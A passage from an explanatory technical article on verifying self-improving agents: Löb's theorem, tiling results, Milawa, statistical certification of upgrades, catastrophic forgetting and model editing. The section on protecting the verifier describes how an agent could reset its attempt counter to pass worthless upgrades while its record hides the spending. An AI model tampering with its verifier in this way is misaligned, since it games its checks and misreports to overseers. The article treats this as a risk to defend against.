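The other construction adds an unknown whole number κ. If κ is greater than zero, any statement the system proves is true when κ − 1 replaces κ. Each agent can then approve a successor whose guarantee lasts one step less. A mathematician working outside the system can show that κ may be as large as anyone likes, but an agent reasoning inside it knows only that its successors are safe if κ is large enough. κ doesn't measure anything in the world that the agent could check.

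Weaver instead changes what an agent needs in order to act. Letting the agent act on a proof of □A as well as on a proof of A would cover the assistant's result, but an agent might prove "either A or □A" without being able to prove either one. Weaver therefore adds the concept of an assertible statement, one that somebody would be fully justified in asserting. His system has a rule for inferring "A is assertible" from A, but no rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, so an agent allowed to act on assertible statements could act on the assistant's result without checking the proof.

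Weaver also shows that if the original arithmetic is sound, his system never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that such a statement is assertible. But the agent can't get from "assertible" to "true" within the system, so its assurance comes from Weaver's proof, which assumes that the original arithmetic is sound. The agent also can't use the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement is either true or false, when it reasons about assertibility.

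Ahrenbach works in logics that describe an agent's knowledge and beliefs, and removes one of the conditions that the proof of Löb's theorem needs. Under this condition, called positive introspection, an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. In his two logics, what the agent knows is still true and its beliefs are still consistent, but the agent has a poorer model of itself. The depot planner might believe that a bridge is open without believing that it believes this, which would make it harder to predict what a successor with the same habits would do. An agent that acts on formal proofs can't drop the condition, because a system with enough arithmetic can always verify a proof that exists, so the condition holds for provability.

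### Trust in degrees

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The best-developed system for such reasoning is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It can't avoid every Dutch book, because a bookmaker with more computing time may know results that the inductor has not yet computed. Garrabrant requires only that no betting strategy that is simple to describe and quick to compute can exploit it without limit.

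A logical inductor trusts its later self in roughly the way van Fraassen's reflection principle requires. On the supposition that it will later give a statement a probability above 80 per cent, it now gives the statement about 80 per cent or more. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also covers only a later stage of the same procedure, which has had more time to compute, and not a procedure that somebody has rewritten. Rewriting the procedure would be equivalent to drugging the subject, as van Fraassen's critics imagine in their objection to his principle.

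An agent that has formed a belief about its later self must still decide whether to change that self. Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew what situation it would face. Agents with other decision theories can have a reason to rewrite themselves even when nothing is wrong with their abilities. For instance, an agent may expect to back out of a threat that would hurt it to carry out, and may want to alter itself now so that it can't back out.

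The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* is that, under five assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. Suppose the depot planner could fix its response to fog today, by writing in a rule to take the ring road, or could leave the choice until there is fog. The theorem would show that writing in the rule gains it nothing. The proof goes as follows:

- Each modification fixes the response to one other situation and can't trigger further modifications (limited self-modification). Its value is the same as that of an outwardly identical action that changes nothing, given that the planner would respond to fog in that way anyway (fine-grained fairness). So writing in the rule is worth no more than the best pair of choices, one for today and one for fog.
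- The planner expects that leaving the fog choice to its later calculation will do at least as well as the best pair it could name now (faith in joint argmax, where "argmax" means the option with the highest expected value).
- The best response to fog considered alone is also part of the best pair (action coordination), and the planner is certain that it will follow its decision rule when there is fog (knowledge of decision procedure). So the best ordinary action today is worth at least as much as writing in the rule.

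The planner doesn't have to know which road it will choose in fog, so to that extent the result respects the Vingean principle. But Demski and colleagues acknowledge how much of the trust they assume rather than prove. They say an earlier version of the theorem rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They think the five-assumption version is better, but still call faith in joint argmax rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is.

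Faith in joint argmax also allows the agent to overestimate how good its later choices will be. A planner could satisfy all five assumptions while wrongly believing that its decisions in fog would be excellent, and it would then see no reason to correct itself. An agent with poor judgement can therefore trust itself in the theorem's sense, just as it can pass Lewis's test of immodesty.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of notes on the theorem, relaxes the assumption so that the agent may undervalue its later choice by a small amount ε. The error does not grow in the proof, so no self-modification looks better by more than ε. To remove even this small incentive to modify itself, the agent would have to learn to value its later choices correctly in every situation that a modification might affect.

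The theorem deals with an agent deciding whether to leave itself unchanged. It is relevant to whether the agent could trust a successor with the same decision rule, but it doesn't help the agent assess a candidate that decides differently. Demski and colleagues also doubt that any realistic theorem could cover every modification. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

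### Milawa

Milawa is a working program that upgrades the part of itself that checks proofs. It is a theorem prover, which means it helps people construct proofs and checks the results. Jared Davis developed it for his doctorate. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how it works.

Milawa starts with a simple proof checker that accepts only proofs with every step written out. Such proofs are enormous. For example, to define a function that tests whether an item is in a list, a user has to prove that the function always finishes, and the proofs for this take up about 3.4 million pairs of data in memory. Milawa therefore upgrades its checker ten times, each time to a more powerful one. The later checkers can accept a whole chain of algebraic rewriting as one step.

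Before each replacement, the current checker must accept a proof of what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim, which is roughly:

new checker accepts a proof of A → there is a full-length proof of A that the original checker would accept

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the claim is about which proofs exist, not whether A is true. Milawa never has to prove that its own logic is sound. The programmers decided that it should treat A as a theorem once an approved checker has accepted it. The logic also doesn't get weaker with each upgrade, since all the checkers use the same one. However, no upgrade can prove a theorem that wasn't already provable in principle. The new checkers only make proofs shorter, though this can determine whether a proof is feasible at all.

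Some changes agents make to their own code have the same form. Lenat's program EURISKO introduced bugs when it replaced a slow equality test with a fast one throughout its code. A verifier like Milawa's could have required a proof that the two tests would always agree at each place where EURISKO made the replacement.

Milawa also shows that the part of a system that makes proposals doesn't have to be reliable. Its user interface lets people skip proofs and add any axiom, and Davis and Myreen describe the interface as entirely unsound. This does no harm, because the verified checker examines the finished proofs separately.

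Davis (2009) writes in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* that trusting a computer-checked proof requires confidence in the logic, a belief that the program accepts only theorems, and some guard against mistakes by the computer. Upgrades to Milawa, Davis's prover, preserve the soundness of its first checker but can't establish it. Davis and Myreen established it with a different theorem prover, HOL4, by proving that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line core follows the logic, and that the software running the core executes it correctly.

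That moves the trust to HOL4, which has to prove that Milawa is sound, something Milawa can't prove itself. A user also has to trust a 200-line program that sets aside memory before the verified code starts, and a mathematical description of part of the processor's instruction set. The physical processor also has to behave as described, which no proof can guarantee.

### What a proof leaves out

Schmidhuber likewise concedes that all real hardware sometimes makes errors, so he suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should treat its theorems as true with some probability.

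A proof about how an upgrade will perform also needs a description of the world, and that description may be wrong. If the depot planner's programmer had turned its rule of thumb about long first legs into an axiom, the planner might have proved that skipping routes with long first legs would save time overall. The proof would have been valid, but the van would still have taken the slower route after the road closed.

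The hardest part is deciding what to prove. Milawa's fidelity claim is unusually precise, but it rules out only one way for an upgrade to go wrong, which is accepting a falsehood. A new checker that rejected every proof would satisfy the claim, so Milawa could approve it and then be unable to prove anything.

A programmer could rule out this case by also requiring the new checker to accept every proof that the old one did. There is no similar fix for most of what people mean by good reasoning, such as weighing evidence properly or knowing when to give up on a problem. An upgrade to these abilities should change the agent's answers, so a proof that the answers stay the same would show that the upgrade had failed. To prove that the new answers are better, the agent would need an exact definition of "better" that covers every question it might face, and people have not agreed on one.

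## How much testing does it take to trust an upgrade?

Testing can show, with a known risk of error, that an upgrade does better than the current version on a chosen measure. It requires no proof about the code, so it also works for changes nobody can analyse. But confirming a small gain can take thousands of tests, and the result applies only to what the agent measured.

### The luckiest candidate

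Suppose the depot planner finds the best route on 70 per cent of days. It generates twenty candidates that are exactly as good as it is, tries each on 100 days of deliveries and keeps the one with the highest score. Scores on 100 days vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If the candidates succeed and fail independently, the highest score will average between 78 and 79 per cent, a false gain of more than eight points. Trying 100 candidates would raise the false gain to more than eleven points, while testing the original twenty on 10,000 days each would reduce it to less than one.

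Using the same test set repeatedly makes this worse. Suppose the planner makes random changes to how it handles particular kinds of day, and keeps any change that raises its score on the same 100 days. After enough changes, it may score close to 100 per cent on those days but still find the best route on only 70 per cent of new ones.

The usual remedy is to choose a candidate on one set of data and confirm it on another. But an agent that keeps modifying itself has to do this many times, and the risk of error accumulates. If each confirmation independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing a worthless candidate, the chance that the agent accepts at least one of 100 worthless candidates is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 per cent.

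### An error budget

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the risk over the agent's whole life. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof before it could rewrite itself. Their version needs a statistical certificate, which is test evidence that bounds the probability of accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent on a stated measure. The agent starts with an error budget δ, say 5 per cent, which is the highest risk it will take of ever making that mistake. In the revised version of the paper, the procedure is as follows:

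1. The agent proposes candidates and may screen them on development data.
2. It picks one and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test it is going to use.
3. Before seeing any results, it reserves part of the budget for this attempt. For attempt number k, call this share αₖ.
4. It runs both versions on the same freshly sampled tasks and compares them pair by pair. It adopts the candidate only if the candidate passes at level αₖ, and it checks that the version it installs is the one it tested.
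5. It records the share as spent, even if the candidate failed, and continues from whichever version is now in use.

One way to divide the budget is to give the kth attempt a share of αₖ = δ/(k(k+1)). With δ at 5 per cent, the first attempt gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the third 0.42 per cent. Because 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first K shares add up to δ(1 − 1/(K+1)), which is always less than δ.

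The theorem is that the probability of ever adopting a non-improving candidate is at most δ. The proof is short. Let Bₖ be the event that the candidate in attempt k is no better than the incumbent and the agent adopts it anyway. Whatever happened in earlier attempts, a valid test passes such a candidate with probability at most αₖ, so P(Bₖ) ≤ αₖ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Therefore

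P(B₁ or B₂ or B₃ ...) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + ... ≤ δ

Each test has to be valid given everything that came before it, so the agent freezes the candidate before sampling new tasks. The attempts don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's later candidates depend on which earlier ones it adopted.

If the measure stays the same throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ every upgrade the agent adopts raises its true score. The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement, because an agent that rejected every candidate would also satisfy it.

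### The rule in trials

Wu and colleagues simulated the rule on a program that estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. An upgrade changes the number of intervals, and the score is the share of 36 problems that the program solves to within a set tolerance. They ran 2,000 simulated histories, each with 40 proposed changes.

One version of the program adopted any change that did better on a quick screening of eight sampled problems. At the looser of two tolerances, it made at least one non-improving change in 76.5 per cent of the histories, and all of those histories included a change that lowered the true score. The certified rule made no such change in any of the 2,000 histories, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2 per cent. Its final score averaged 77.7 per cent, against 75.8 per cent for screening alone, but it used about nine times as many comparisons.

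These figures support confirming upgrades on new data more strongly than they support the lifetime budget. A rule that tested each change separately at the 5 per cent level also made no errors and reached a very slightly higher score with fewer comparisons. At the stricter tolerance, even the eight-problem screening made no errors and ended with the same score as the certified rule.

A lifetime budget can also make an agent reject good upgrades. In another simulation, where the largest gains available were fairly small, the budget reduced the share of histories with an error from about 4 per cent to 0.15 per cent. But the agent accepted only 0.32 real improvements per history, compared with 1.3 when it tested each change separately. Nearly all the errors the budget prevented were adoptions of changes that had no effect, so an agent that loses little by adopting a useless change might reasonably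 prefer the looser rule.

The researchers also used the rule to train an image classifier. In each of two rounds, they trained three versions from the incumbent and picked the one that did best on development images. The first round's pick beat the incumbent by 11.7 points on those images and by 11.9 points on 25,000 fresh draws from a separate pool, so they adopted it. The second round's pick was 0.43 points better on the development images. But on fresh draws, only the pick was right 401 times and only the incumbent was right 405 times, so they kept the incumbent. Each test on fresh draws took about half a minute, after more than an hour of training.

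### The price of a small gain

The number of tests depends mostly on how small a gain the agent wants to detect. Let m be the true gain, a the share of the error budget for this attempt and b the chance of missing the gain. For a simple test that compares the average difference with a fixed threshold, Wu and colleagues show that the following number of paired observations is enough:

n > (2/m²)(√ln(1/a) + √ln(1/b))²

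The first attempt needs about 59,000 pairs to detect a gain of 2 percentage points (m = 0.02) with a 10 per cent chance of missing it (b = 0.1) and a total budget of 5 per cent. Halving the gain would quadruple the number of pairs. The attempt number matters much less. The hundredth attempt gets about a five-thousandth of the first attempt's share of the budget but needs only about twice as many pairs.

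These figures are upper bounds for one simple test, and better tests need fewer pairs. The simple test allows for the two versions getting different results on every task, but a candidate usually agrees with its incumbent on most of them. For the image classifier, Wu and colleagues used a test that counts only the tasks where exactly one version succeeded, and checks whether the candidate won more of them than chance would explain. The last column of the table gives rough numbers for a case where the candidate alone succeeds on 3 per cent of tasks and the incumbent alone on 1 per cent, which is still a gain of two points.

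| Attempt | Share of error budget | Pairs sufficient for the simple test | Pairs for the test that ignores ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 59,000 | about 1,100 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 92,000 | about 2,100 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 126,000 | about 3,300 |

The computation needed also depends on what counts as one observation. To certify a trained model, the agent can compare the two versions on one test question at a time, which takes little computation. To certify a new training method, it has to compare complete training runs. One of the paper's older records shows a training change that raised an image classifier's accuracy by an average of 2.2 points over 30 pairs of runs, but the lower bound on the true gain was −66 points, and the researchers do not count it as a certified improvement. Recursive self-improvement relies most on changes to how an agent learns, and these are among the changes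 that take the most computation to certify.

An agent that can't run enough tests will mostly miss good upgrades. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that keep the same language model and change their harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around it. They generated 288 proposed changes for solving data-science programming problems and tested them on sets of 48 tasks. Only two proposals met the target, which was a gain of at least 5 points from tasks the agent had been failing, with limited change on the rest.

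When the researchers evaluated the proposals on separate tasks, between 26 and 39 per cent appeared to meet the target, depending on how the model had generated them. These estimates are rough, and the highest has an uncertainty range of 14 to 65 per cent. But further tests of one rejected proposal supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on those separate tasks. In the original test, its estimated gain from failed tasks had been well above the target, but the lower bound was 3.8 points, short of the required 5.

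An agent's upgrades need more testing as it improves, because the gains still available are smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that, for any test with a fixed risk of error, the amount of testing needed in the worst case to tell a small gain from a small loss grows at least in inverse proportion to the room left for improvement.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

If an agent checks the results of an ordinary test as they come in and stops once the candidate is clearly ahead, it saves time but is more likely to accept a worthless upgrade. Each check gives a worthless candidate another chance to be ahead by luck.

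Some tests remain valid no matter when the agent stops testing, and they work like a betting game. The agent starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and stakes half of its current fortune on the candidate in every comparison. If only the candidate succeeds, the fortune is multiplied by 1.5. If only the incumbent succeeds, it is halved, and a tie leaves it unchanged. When the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets don't favour the agent, and Ville's inequality implies that the probability of the fortune ever reaching 1/a is at most a. To limit the risk of adopting such a candidate to 2.5 per cent, the agent can wait until its fortune reaches 40, which ten wins in a row would achieve.

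Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, designs an agent around such tests. Its base model never changes, and every change to its instructions or tools must pass a test that can stop at any time. The agent also logs each decision and how much of the error budget it used. On 52 software-repair problems, the design's full set of mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one strong base model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each result comes from a single run. Sengupta also left out the statistical test for changes to instructions and tools because it took too long, so the gains are not evidence that this test works.

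The design's guarantees also assume that test tasks come from a source the agent doesn't influence. But an agent that modifies itself may generate its own training data, write its own tests or change which tasks people give it. For example, a depot might send harder routes to a faster planner. Sengupta treats the claim that the guarantees still hold in these conditions as an open conjecture, but points out that a theorem's conclusion can be true even when its assumptions fail.

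### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for average driving time doesn't cover anything else, such as how the planner performs when a road closes. Even on the measure it covers, a better average can hide losses on tasks the agent used to do well. Cai and colleagues propose estimating the gain on previously failed tasks separately from the loss on the rest, and adopting a change only if the gain exceeds the largest loss the evidence allows. Suppose the planner fails on 20 per cent of tasks, and a change improves those results enough to add 5 points to its overall score. If its average score on the other 80 per cent changes by no more than 4 points, the overall score loses at most 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points there, so the net gain is at least 1.8 points.

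Some upgrades are worth having even if they don't raise the score, for instance because they make the agent cheaper to run, so an agent might accept any candidate that is at most slightly worse, within a set tolerance. Small losses can then add up even if every test is statistically sound, as in the earlier example of fifty changes that each made the planner 1 per cent worse. In 2021, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem, known as bio-creep, in updates to medical prediction algorithms. According to Wu and colleagues, the three researchers considered policies that compare a new version with approved models, as well as limits on the number or proportion of bad approvals.

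If each new version of the planner must stay within 1 point of the original, not just the previous version, the total loss can't exceed 1 point unless a test result is wrong. Requiring strict improvement avoids bio-creep, but it rules out a more efficient version of equal quality unless the measure includes efficiency.

A certificate also doesn't show that the agent will be able to improve again. Cai and colleagues prove this with two imaginary agents that start out identical, each able to do one of four equally likely tasks. The same first upgrade passes the same tests and lets both agents do two. One agent's next upgrade lets it do three, while nothing the other agent proposes afterwards makes any difference. No test up to and including the first upgrade could have told them apart. The example doesn't show how often real agents get stuck this way, but it does mean that an agent that cares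 about later improvements has to test its ability to make them, which is much harder to measure than its score on today's tasks.

### Upgrades that make learning harder

An upgrade can also raise an agent's score while making what it learns less reliable. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) explains this in terms of capacity, roughly the number of different patterns a learner can fit. The more patterns it can fit, the less evidence a good fit provides. Suppose the depot planner predicts that a delivery will be late if the distance is above some threshold. No threshold would make it predict that a 5-kilometre delivery will be late and a 10-kilometre one won't, so if the rule fits a month of deliveries, that is some evidence that distance matters. A planner that could fit any pattern would fit the month perfectly even if the delays were random.

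The standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of cases for which a family of rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The distance rule has a VC dimension of 1.

An agent has a learning guarantee if, for any accuracy and confidence it wants, some fixed number of examples is enough to learn from, wherever they come from. Wang and colleagues show that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if its reachable family, the set of all rules it could come to use through upgrades it would accept, has a finite VC dimension. If that dimension is K, then with n examples the gap between observed and true error is, with high probability, at most about √(K/n) for every rule in the family at once, ignoring constants and a term for the confidence level. If the dimension is infinite,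 no number of examples is enough for every possible source.

The limit on capacity has to apply to all the agent's possible versions taken together. The paper originally limited each version's capacity separately, and its revision corrects this. Suppose each version of the planner uses one fixed rule and can't learn. Each then has a VC dimension of zero, but together the possible versions may include every possible rule. A planner that picks among them by test score has the same problem as the one that picked the luckiest of twenty candidates.

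Wang and colleagues propose accepting an upgrade only if it passes two checks. The new version must stay within a family whose capacity the agent limited in advance, and its error on a validation set must fall by at least 2e + t. Here e is the largest gap between validation error and true error for any rule in the family, and t is the real improvement the agent requires. Write V for validation error and R for true error. Then

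R(new) ≤ V(new) + e ≤ V(old) − e − t ≤ R(old) − t

so every accepted upgrade reduces the true error by at least t. Because e covers the whole family at once, the agent can use the same validation set for any number of upgrades, provided that it fixed the family and the thresholds before looking at the set. Wu and colleagues put no such limit on the candidates, but need newly sampled tests for each one.

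In experiments in the paper's first version, an agent with both checks accepted a few early changes and then stopped, with a lower test error. Agents without the checks kept expanding the set of rules they could learn, and their test error rose as they became more complex. The paper calls these agents' policies "destructive". The comparison illustrates how the damage happens, but not how often it would happen to an ordinary agent. In the theory, the worst case is an agent that values extra capacity for its own sake, even slightly. It will keep adding capacity as long as its fit to the data gets no worse.

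The theorem is hard to apply to large neural networks. The usual capacity bounds grow with the number of weights, so a network with billions of weights would need billions of examples before the bounds guaranteed anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. An agent with unlimited capacity therefore loses a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but it may still learn well from the data it encounters. There is also no practical way to calculate a capacity limit that remains valid when an agent changes several of its parts at once.

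### Protecting the verifier

All these guarantees assume that the agent can't alter its verifier, the part that decides whether a candidate is acceptable. In Wu and colleagues' method, the verifier includes the scoring rule, access to the fresh test data, the certificate calculation and the record of how much error budget is left. An agent that reset its attempt number to 1 after every test would give each candidate a 2.5 per cent share of the error budget. If it tested 100 worthless candidates this way, it could have up to a 92 per cent chance of accepting at least one, although its record would never show more than 2.5 per cent used.

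An agent can't correct faults in a fixed verifier, such as a bad measure of success, just as EURISKO couldn't correct faults in the code that Lenat protected. Milawa can safely replace its proof checker because it has an exact statement of what the new checker must preserve. An agent that wants a better measure of good planning usually has no such statement, and a certificate issued under the old measure doesn't show that the new measure is better.

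Wang and colleagues suggest making the verifier unchangeable, having something outside the agent enforce it, or requiring every change to the verifier to pass a further check. That further check would itself need protection, and they do not claim to have solved that problem.

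## What else changes when a neural network's weights are changed?

Changing a network's weights to improve one ability usually changes others too, because many abilities depend on the same weights. Careful training can prevent most of the decline in benchmark scores, but the network may also lose abilities that the benchmarks don't cover.

### Shared weights and super weights

Each layer of a neural network combines the numbers it receives with its weights and passes the results on. A language model usually has no set of weights used only for French or only for arithmetic, so a change made for one can affect the other. A route planner written as ordinary code, by contrast, might have a separate routine for closed roads.

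A few weights also matter far more than the rest. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. The model's average score on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose from 5.7 to 1,211. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely words. Setting 7,000 other unusually large weights to zero lowered the average score by less than one point.

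This super weight is in an early layer, where it produces an exceptionally large number that every later layer receives. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81 per cent. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9 per cent.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by zeroing one to six weights in each. Zeroing the two largest weights in five other models had no effect, but size is a poor guide to which weights are critical, so the test may have missed some.

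They also trained the small model OLMo-1B on school science questions, changing only 100 weights they had ranked as likely super weights. Accuracy fell from 61 to 25 per cent, which is what random guessing would score. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64 per cent, though they tried this only once. The number of weights an upgrade changes is therefore a poor measure of the damage it can do.

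### Catastrophic forgetting

Most collateral damage comes from ordinary training. Catastrophic forgetting is a drastic loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new, and two weights are enough to show how it happens. Suppose the depot planner predicts delays in minutes with the formula

delay = a × rain + b × traffic

where a and b are both 5. Its old task is city streets on wet, busy days (rain = 1, traffic = 1). The true delay there is 10 minutes, which is what it predicts. Its new task is an empty motorway in the rain (rain = 1, traffic = 0), where the true delay is 9 minutes but it predicts 5.

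Training on the motorway adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Traffic there is zero, so b has no effect on the prediction, and training raises a to 9 while leaving b at 5. The planner now predicts the motorway time correctly but predicts 14 minutes for the city streets.

With a = 9 and b = 1, the planner would have got both tasks right. It had enough capacity for both, but the motorway data did not require a lower b.

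### How much language models forget

Developers fine-tune language models mostly in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, which often come from people or another model. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two methods on three tasks. For supervised training, they used correct answers from a larger model and went through the data twice. They then measured the average loss in performance on tasks they had not trained on, including mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives these losses in percentage points, and a negative loss is a slight improvement.

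| Model | New task | Supervised: gain / loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
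| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern when they trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less. They measured the change on the new task with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y)/π(y))

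where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum covers all possible answers. The divergence is zero if training changed nothing.

One test of this explanation used a tiny network that was taught to label pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. In this further training, an answer counted as correct if it was odd for an odd digit or even for an even one. Reinforcement learning could let the network keep giving whichever even answers it already favoured for even digits. One version of supervised training labelled every even digit "0", so the network had to abandon its other correct answers.

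KL divergence on the digits, a measure of how far the network's answers had moved from its original ones, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing, whether it was trained with supervised labels or reinforcement learning. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent, depending on how it was measured. Training on supervised labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible made the network forget even less than reinforcement learning did. So the advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from staying close to the network's existing answers, not from rewards as such.

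The relation was weaker in the language models, at 71 per cent. Chen and colleagues report that it did not always hold in their experiments, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger shift on a new task should harm performance on old ones.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from poorly chosen training settings, especially the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They repeated Chen and colleagues' worst case, Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples. Supervised training then matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no loss on other tasks.

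They also trained Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry questions and tested it on nine kinds of older ability. With settings chosen for both old and new abilities, the model gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost an average of 1.4 on the rest. Choosing the settings by the chemistry score alone added 2.2 points to the gain and 7.1 to the loss. Good settings didn't always prevent forgetting, however. On bar exam questions, a gain of 23.3 points still came with a loss of 9.9 elsewhere.

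Reinforcement learning still has an advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues had also varied the learning rate, and supervised training still caused more forgetting for the same gain. But the very large losses in the table overstate how much forgetting supervised training must cause. They better indicate what might happen to an agent that chooses its training settings by looking only at the ability it wants to improve.

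### Three ways to protect old abilities

One defence is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. If the depot planner trains on the city streets and the motorway together, it learns a = 9 and b = 1. Replay requires extra computation and access to the old data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that replay is rarely possible with modern language models, because their developers keep some or all of the original training data private.

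*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes having the current model answer a small number of old questions, then training on the answers that score well. The method requires the old questions and a reliable way to score the answers, and a model that has already lost an ability will produce few answers worth reusing.

A second defence penalizes distance from the old weights. Suppose training minimizes the planner's squared error on the motorway plus the squared change in its weights. Only a needs to move, so the quantity to minimize is

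(9 − a)² + (a − 5)²

which is smallest at a = 7. The planner is now two minutes out on both tasks, so it has given up part of the improvement and still lost part of the old ability. A refinement that James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, elastic weight consolidation, applies a larger penalty to weights that seem important for old tasks. But as the clothing experiment showed, even distances adjusted for importance predict forgetting only roughly.

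The third defence restricts training to weight changes that don't affect predictions on old tasks. In the city, rain and traffic are both 1, so raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged. If training allows only such changes, the planner again reaches a = 9 and b = 1. The planner needs the old examples once, to work out which changes are safe, but doesn't have to keep training on them.

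However, every protected task reduces the room for new learning. If the planner also had to preserve its predictions for dry, busy days (rain = 0, traffic = 1), b could not change. Then a could not change either without disturbing the city prediction, and the planner could not learn the motorway. A large network has far more room, but an agent that keeps upgrading itself will keep adding abilities to protect.

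Some newer defences against forgetting need no old data. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting to the part of a language model that scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The damage was concentrated in the weights for tokens that rarely appear in the new data. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven of eight set-ups, with models of up to 12 billion weights. The eighth was unstable. Correcting the affected weights after training was much less effective, recovering less than 5 per cent.

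*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting mainly to training examples that contradict something the model is confident about. Ignoring the conflicting tokens nearly eliminated forgetting on its benchmarks. But when a model is confidently wrong, those are the tokens it most needs to learn from, so ignoring them could preserve its mistakes.

### Rewriting one fact

Model editing calculates a weight change that replaces a single stored fact, without a long course of training. The best-known method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which Kevin Meng and three colleagues published in 2022. ROME treats a table of weights W in one of the model's layers as a store of facts. A list of numbers k, the key, represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and Wk is what the layer supplies about it. To make the model place the tower in Rome, the method first finds a list v that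 would produce that answer. It then replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C summarizes the keys found in a large sample of ordinary text, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, so the layer now supplies the new fact. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

The formula also shows why an edit affects other facts. For a different key q, the layer's output moves by

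(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q)/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

Including C keeps this effect small for keys that are common in ordinary text, but rarely reduces it to zero. Suppose each edit moves an unrelated fact by 2 per cent of a full correction. One edit would hardly matter, but 1,000 would add up to 20 full corrections if they all moved the fact in the same direction, or about 0.6 of a full correction if their directions were random.

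### Thousands of edits

In 2024, Jia-Chen Gu and colleagues tested four editing methods on eight general tasks and concluded that editing could significantly damage a model's reasoning and question answering. Akshat Gupta, Anurag Rao and Gopala Anumanchipalli studied the editing method ROME and MEMIT, which extends ROME to write many facts at once. They found that a model's abilities declined gradually as edits accumulated and then collapsed abruptly.

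Newer methods allow many more edits before a model's general abilities decline. *HiEdit* (2026) tested editing methods on Llama-3-8B with standard language tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. With the older methods, most scores fell sharply after 5,000 edits. *HiEdit*'s method, which changes different weights from edit to edit, kept most scores close to their original values after 10,000 edits.

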